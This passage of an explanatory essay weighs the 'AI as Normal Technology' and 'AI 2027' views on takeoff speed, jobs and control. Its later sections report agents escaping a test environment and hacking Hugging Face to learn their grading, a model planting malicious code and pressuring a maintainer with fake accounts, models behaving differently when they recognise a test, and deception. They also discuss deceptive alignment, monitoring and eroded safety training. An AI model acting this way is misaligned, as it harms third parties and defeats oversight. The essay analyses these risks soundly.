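Kokotajlo and colleagues do not assume this can go on forever. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year and the multiplier then jumps to 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before research hit diminishing returns. Felten had expected diminishing returns to prevent an explosion. The forecasters think AI would get through years of research in weeks before returns diminished.

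Their scenario also does not require the whole economy to adopt AI quickly. The adopters that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their newest models. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Institutions would then have months to adjust to changes that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Some people in the industry expect much the same. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that an AI able to develop its own successor might come soon and would "utterly transform the economy".

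Narayanan and Kapoor had said in the essay that automation of AI research would probably grow gradually, without a single moment of takeoff. The AI Futures Project agreed that there would be no sudden jump, but pointed out that smooth growth can still be extremely steep. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens after AI research speeds up. Narayanan and Kapoor think the remaining obstacles lie outside the AI system, where a better design cannot remove them. Their opponents think a sufficiently capable AI would find ways around most of them.

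### What both sides accept

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft. He, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of the "AI 2027" team had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

The statement depends on the term *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work by itself at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do faster and at lower cost. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They expect that when AI takes over one task, people will move to others, and that the parts of the work AI cannot do will slow the rest. Both also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade, since it could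 take over the new tasks as well.

They expected AI to beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, yet none of them would be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also expected that AI would not be discovering new science independently in early 2029. That forecast already looks too cautious, at least if mathematics counts as science, because AI solved several famous open problems in 2026.

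Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland about how and when strong AGI could arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035.

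### The evidence from 2026

The forecasters expect fast change to begin in AI research, where AI has clearly taken over a lot of the work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This shows that engineers at one leading company trust AI with most of their code, but not that AI does 90% of their work. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's job, and that the rest was deciding what to build and testing, integrating and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made that third instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, engineers would get at most 1.5 times as much done.

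In September, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Generous ratings would inflate the level more than the trend, so the rapid rise is probably real. But the figure does not show whether Claude led the most important work, or how much faster research went as a result.

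Measuring the speed directly is difficult. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran experiments comparing developers working with and without AI. By February 2026, more and more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made it look less useful than it was (METR 2026). Surveys have problems too. In one that METR published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 2 as of March 2026, up from 1.3 a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate such gains. METR also found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of its small sample and its wording.

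There are signs that the work AI does not do is limiting the gains from the work it does, as Narayanan would expect. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the "AI 2027" scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. In August the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of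 1.7, which would put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

This is the best evidence so far for the forecasters' side. If the estimate is right, AI is doing much more for Anthropic's research than writing code. But METR would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues said METR's report influenced them more than anything else. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Since their forecasts moved this much on one uncertain estimate, they could move back. Faster research at one company is also only the first step in the process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and they had already acknowledged that invention might speed up.

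In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested AI on work outside AI companies' laboratories by giving six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This gap supports the claim that benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness. But the tasks came from a single employer, and a model can fall short on every task while still saving people a lot of time. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Earlier that year, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability.

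US unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to the trade publication HRD America, though hiring had stalled and payrolls had shrunk by 6,000. The rate rules out mass replacement of workers so far, but it could still hide trouble in particular occupations or among young people looking for a first job. It is also barely useful for choosing between the two views, because neither predicted mass unemployment by now. In "AI 2027", AI takes some jobs and creates others in late 2026, and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil.

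### "Unless and until"

Narayanan (2026) updated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on July 9, 2026. He said the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

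Narayanan thought people were treating four different things as one: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. None of them automatically brings the others. An AI that improves its own design might get much faster and cheaper without becoming more creative, because a computer can check speed and cost but not creativity. It also could not shorten the 10 to 15 years that clinical trials often take. He thought existing models could already transform the economy, but that companies and regulators would need a couple of decades to make it happen.

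His doubts about creativity are already somewhat less convincing. He allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics, but AI has since solved much more prominent problems in the field. However, his own argument implies that progress in mathematics would be rapid, because computers can check many proofs.

Narayanan relied on history to judge how AI would affect jobs. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. The number of radiologists has grown, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had expected them to be basically extinct within five years. Narayanan also said that the number of human translators had stayed roughly stable, although his 2025 essay with Kapoor had named translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. In all these cases, machines did part of a job and left the rest to people. The examples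 are good evidence about AI that does the same, but not about strong AGI, as Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in the joint statement.

The "unless and until" condition makes the framework harder to test, because slow change confirms it while fast change might only show that the discontinuity has arrived. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, but admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. They had also described their thesis as "almost tautological" to many readers, which is a weakness in a prediction.

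Two of their claims could still prove wrong. In the joint statement, they accepted that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. That question could stay open until 2035. The claim that no laboratory milestone will suddenly end human work could be tested much sooner, perhaps in 2027 if Lifland and colleagues are right, but it will be hard to agree on what counts as the milestone. Narayanan noted that a company could use the term "recursive self-improvement" for anything from automated tuning to replacing the world's AI researchers. Lifland and colleagues define the milestone more strictly, as an AI that a company would choose over the best human team. If such an AI appears and most people still have jobs several years later, Narayanan will have been right about the part of his argument that his critics find least plausible.

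## Whether advanced AI can be kept under control

Slow adoption does not by itself make AI safe, because a company can lose control of an agent while testing it, and a criminal can use a model before hospitals or law firms adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make a separate argument about safety later in "AI as Normal Technology". They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely but expect people and institutions to stay in charge.

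### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's *capability*, what it can do when asked, from its *power*, its ability to change the world around it. People who fear superintelligence expect AI to gain power as it becomes more capable, and expect that power to lead to a loss of control. Because they doubt that anyone could keep power from a sufficiently capable AI, they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on withholding power. On a New York Times podcast, Narayanan explained that power depends partly on where people deploy a system, and said "that environment is something that we control" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025). The Ezra Klein Show's October 2026 interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, takes its title from the same distinction. Klein asked him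 whether AI is a kind of "alien mind" or close enough to earlier technologies for people to have a road map.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. They see AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who use it and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

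In the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe many ways to limit a system's power. An operator can give it access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would soon approve actions without checking them, or the operator would lose out to a less careful competitor. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of most people's work.

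*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique posted in May 2026, objects that the comparison is true by definition, because any improvement in AI also improves "people with AI". In chess, teams of a person and a program once beat the best programs, but since about 2013 the person has added nothing. The critic also thinks intelligence and power are harder to separate than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but they hire clever people, and an AI with a goal could hire people and other AIs.

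The objection about chess is a good one. A person who approves whatever the AI proposes is part of a very capable team but does not control the AI in any useful sense. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends much more on the limits institutions place on AI than on how well people and AI work together.

### Two predictions and the mathematics of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass people at most tasks. They think this happens mainly where speed matters, as in chess. In many other areas, they argue, chance limits what anyone can achieve, and people are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at persuading others to act against their own interest or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

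*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites forecasting results from the Forecasting Research Institute. By spring 2026, language models had passed the median member of the public and were about 20% behind "superforecasters", people with outstanding records. On a straight-line projection, the models would catch up by mid-2027. The critic treats this as the prediction failing, but matching superforecasters would not refute it; AI would have to move clearly ahead, which these results do not show. If chance limits everyone's accuracy, AI should catch up with the best people and then level off, and a straight-line projection cannot show whether it will.

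The evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret. The critic cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, given personal details about the people it was debating, was usually more persuasive than human opponents. But people gave up nothing by changing their minds in these debates. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same complaint about earlier tests, where the largest sacrifice was giving a £20 bonus to charity. The critic also points to suicides that people have linked to chatbots. Those cases are a serious reason for concern, but they can't settle the prediction because they don't show how chatbots compare with trained human persuaders. A chatbot could also do great harm without being better than a skilled manipulator, because it can talk to millions of people at once.

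Mathematics is much better evidence against a human ceiling. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse", posted on LessWrong in December, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

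Speed is probably not the whole explanation. A machine that simply searched faster should do best at finding counterexamples, but among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for a few tasks where AI would far outperform people, and mathematics is now one of them. It is less clear how many others there are. Chance plays no part in whether a theorem is true, so success in mathematics is little evidence that AI will be good at forecasting elections, but it may be better evidence for programming or engineering design.

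The mathematics results also support the distinction between capability and power. Proving a major theorem does not give a model access to money, computers or weapons. People still decide what to connect it to, as long as their security works.

### Would a dangerous AI fail early?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that it may really be zero and that observation or research could show whether it is. They do not mean that the risk is small. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. An estimate of a 10% risk of nuclear war is different, because it mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more research would do little to change that.

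*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI is more like nuclear war, since the outcome depends on billions of decisions about how to use it. It also argues that the possible harm is so large that even a low probability justifies prioritizing the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents and poker players can estimate it from the rules of the game, but nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the risk from AI, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

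AI risk probably involves both kinds of uncertainty. Researchers can find out whether training tends to produce models that hide their goals, but not whether a company in a hurry will deploy such a model anyway.

In the best-known story about misalignment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with the example of a robot sent to the store to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organizations trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones, so an AI that takes orders too literally would fail long before it could do much damage.

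This works well against an AI that lacks common sense, but less well against one that understands perfectly what people want and behaves well until they trust it. This behavior is usually called *deceptive alignment*. A deceptive system would pass the tests in minor roles, so passing them would prove little. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and build defenses that work even if a model turns against them. The critic doubts that this will be enough, because models tend to become harder to interpret as they improve, and people already give them consequential work.

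The argument also depends on companies being patient. Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as evidence that carelessness is bad for business: Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, Cruise lost its license and fell behind, and the more cautious Waymo took the lead. They admit that social media went differently because its harms are much harder to trace to a product. They leave military AI out of the essay, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. This is a large gap, because a military that fears falling behind an enemy has an unusually strong reason to trust a system too soon.

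### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 several AI agents caused trouble before anyone had deployed them. OpenAI announced on July 21 that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argued that self-serving hype was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes, and that the real lesson was not that AI had gone rogue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) took the matter more seriously. It placed three incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk and asked whether leading companies had crossed a shared capability threshold.

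One of the three happened in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute described the case in October in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" and said no harm had resulted. The test ran with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking, so it shows little about ordinary use.

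The institute's later replays of the scenario are more worrying than the incident itself. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Misunderstanding therefore does not seem to explain the behavior, and a test that only asked the model for its opinion would have missed the problem. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they more often said they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or they may behave better when they recognize a test. These results do not rule out the second explanation, which is the one the critics fear.

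In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) changed part of their position in response to such cases. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. These concessions are substantial because the argument about minor and major roles assumes that a system cannot do much before someone deploys it.

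They still see the incidents mainly as security failures. They say known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. They expect additional spending on control to achieve more than additional spending on alignment. But they do not think control is a solved problem or that old security methods are enough, and they expect it to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. They also think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, since the misbehavior became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an agent that hid its traces well might never have been noticed.

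OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra fits their account better. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, OpenAI found the problem before customers had the model and gave up the launch because of it. But this case shows only that tests can catch a model that misbehaves during testing. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models were becoming harder to oversee.

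### Misuse, resilience and nonproliferation

Misuse is a different problem because the AI may do exactly what its user wants. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this can never be the main defense, because a model often cannot tell which requests are harmful. Their example is phishing, where an attacker sends an employee a deceptive email to steal a password. The attacker may ask a model to summarize public profiles and then to write a friendly, persuasive message. Each request looks like ordinary office work or marketing, and only the attacker knows that they are part of a phishing attempt. A model with much more information about its users could judge their intent better, but someone could steal that private data.

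Other researchers at CITP have found a second reason that refusals are fragile. Xiangyu Qi, Prateek Mittal, Peter Henderson and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small amount of further training can weaken a model's safety training, even when the person doing it means no harm. They later found that safety training often affects little more than the first few words of a model's answer, and they proposed ways to extend its effect further into the answer. Better training may fix some of this fragility, but it would not give a model the missing context.

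Narayanan and Kapoor want most defenses placed where attacks arrive. For phishing, these are email filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic risk, because AI only has to lower the skill an attacker needs. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical experience, and that governments can act now to make all of these harder to get.

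This is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's general preference for *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over *nonproliferation*, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation policies include licenses for developers and bans on open-weight models. They think such limits are hard to enforce, because knowledge of how to build AI is widespread and costs keep falling. If everyone relied on a few companies' models, a flaw in one could also affect thousands of products at once.

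They concede that the two goals can conflict. Most measures for resilience, such as protecting whistleblowers or giving the government more technical experts, make sense whatever AI becomes. But encouraging open-weight models, which would spread power if AI is a normal technology, could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend encouraging these models cautiously and being ready to change course.

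### The exchange with Derek Thompson

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called "AI as Normal Technology" one of the best and wisest pieces he had seen about AI. He accepted that economic growth and employment looked much as they would with a normal technology, but asked what would follow if the essay was wrong. He thought AI was abnormal in its risks because it develops abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this could justify "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

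Narayanan and Kapoor replied on May 21, 2026. They acknowledged that their argument about slow adoption does not apply to misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganize a company first. But they set out three signs of an extraordinary measure: it acts on harms that have not yet happened, it restricts people other than those who do the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They argued that the more of these signs a measure shows, the stronger its justification should be.

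Their reply, which the Knight First Amendment Institute also published, compares AI with nuclear weapons and with encryption. Limiting nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and at times military force, and it partly worked only because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, then largely gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor did not oppose every restriction. They considered export controls on chips a modest step, and thought testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they expected the gap between the best models and widely available ones to be a few months at most.

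Later measurements mostly agree with them. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?". In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. That is longer than they expected, and it could matter a great deal if defenders used the time well.

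So far, they are struggling to keep up. Clubic reported that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but if that share holds as the total doubles, the number they exploit will double too. In Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Large companies can do better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, according to Krebs on Security, but many maintainers have far fewer staff.

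These figures weaken the 2025 essay's claim that automated searches for flaws tend to favor defenders. Finding a flaw helps a defender only after someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves thought AI could plausibly give attackers the advantage, and they called for urgent action.

The figures also narrow their disagreement with Thompson. A restriction that delays attackers by six months is of little use if the flaws are still there afterward, so it cannot replace the investment Narayanan and Kapoor want. But hospitals, schools and volunteer programmers cannot repair their systems overnight, and a temporary limit on the most dangerous capabilities could give them time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such limits may help in the short run. They blame slow and divided government for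 the lack of investment in resilience, and warn that without that investment, officials may have to take the extraordinary measures after all.
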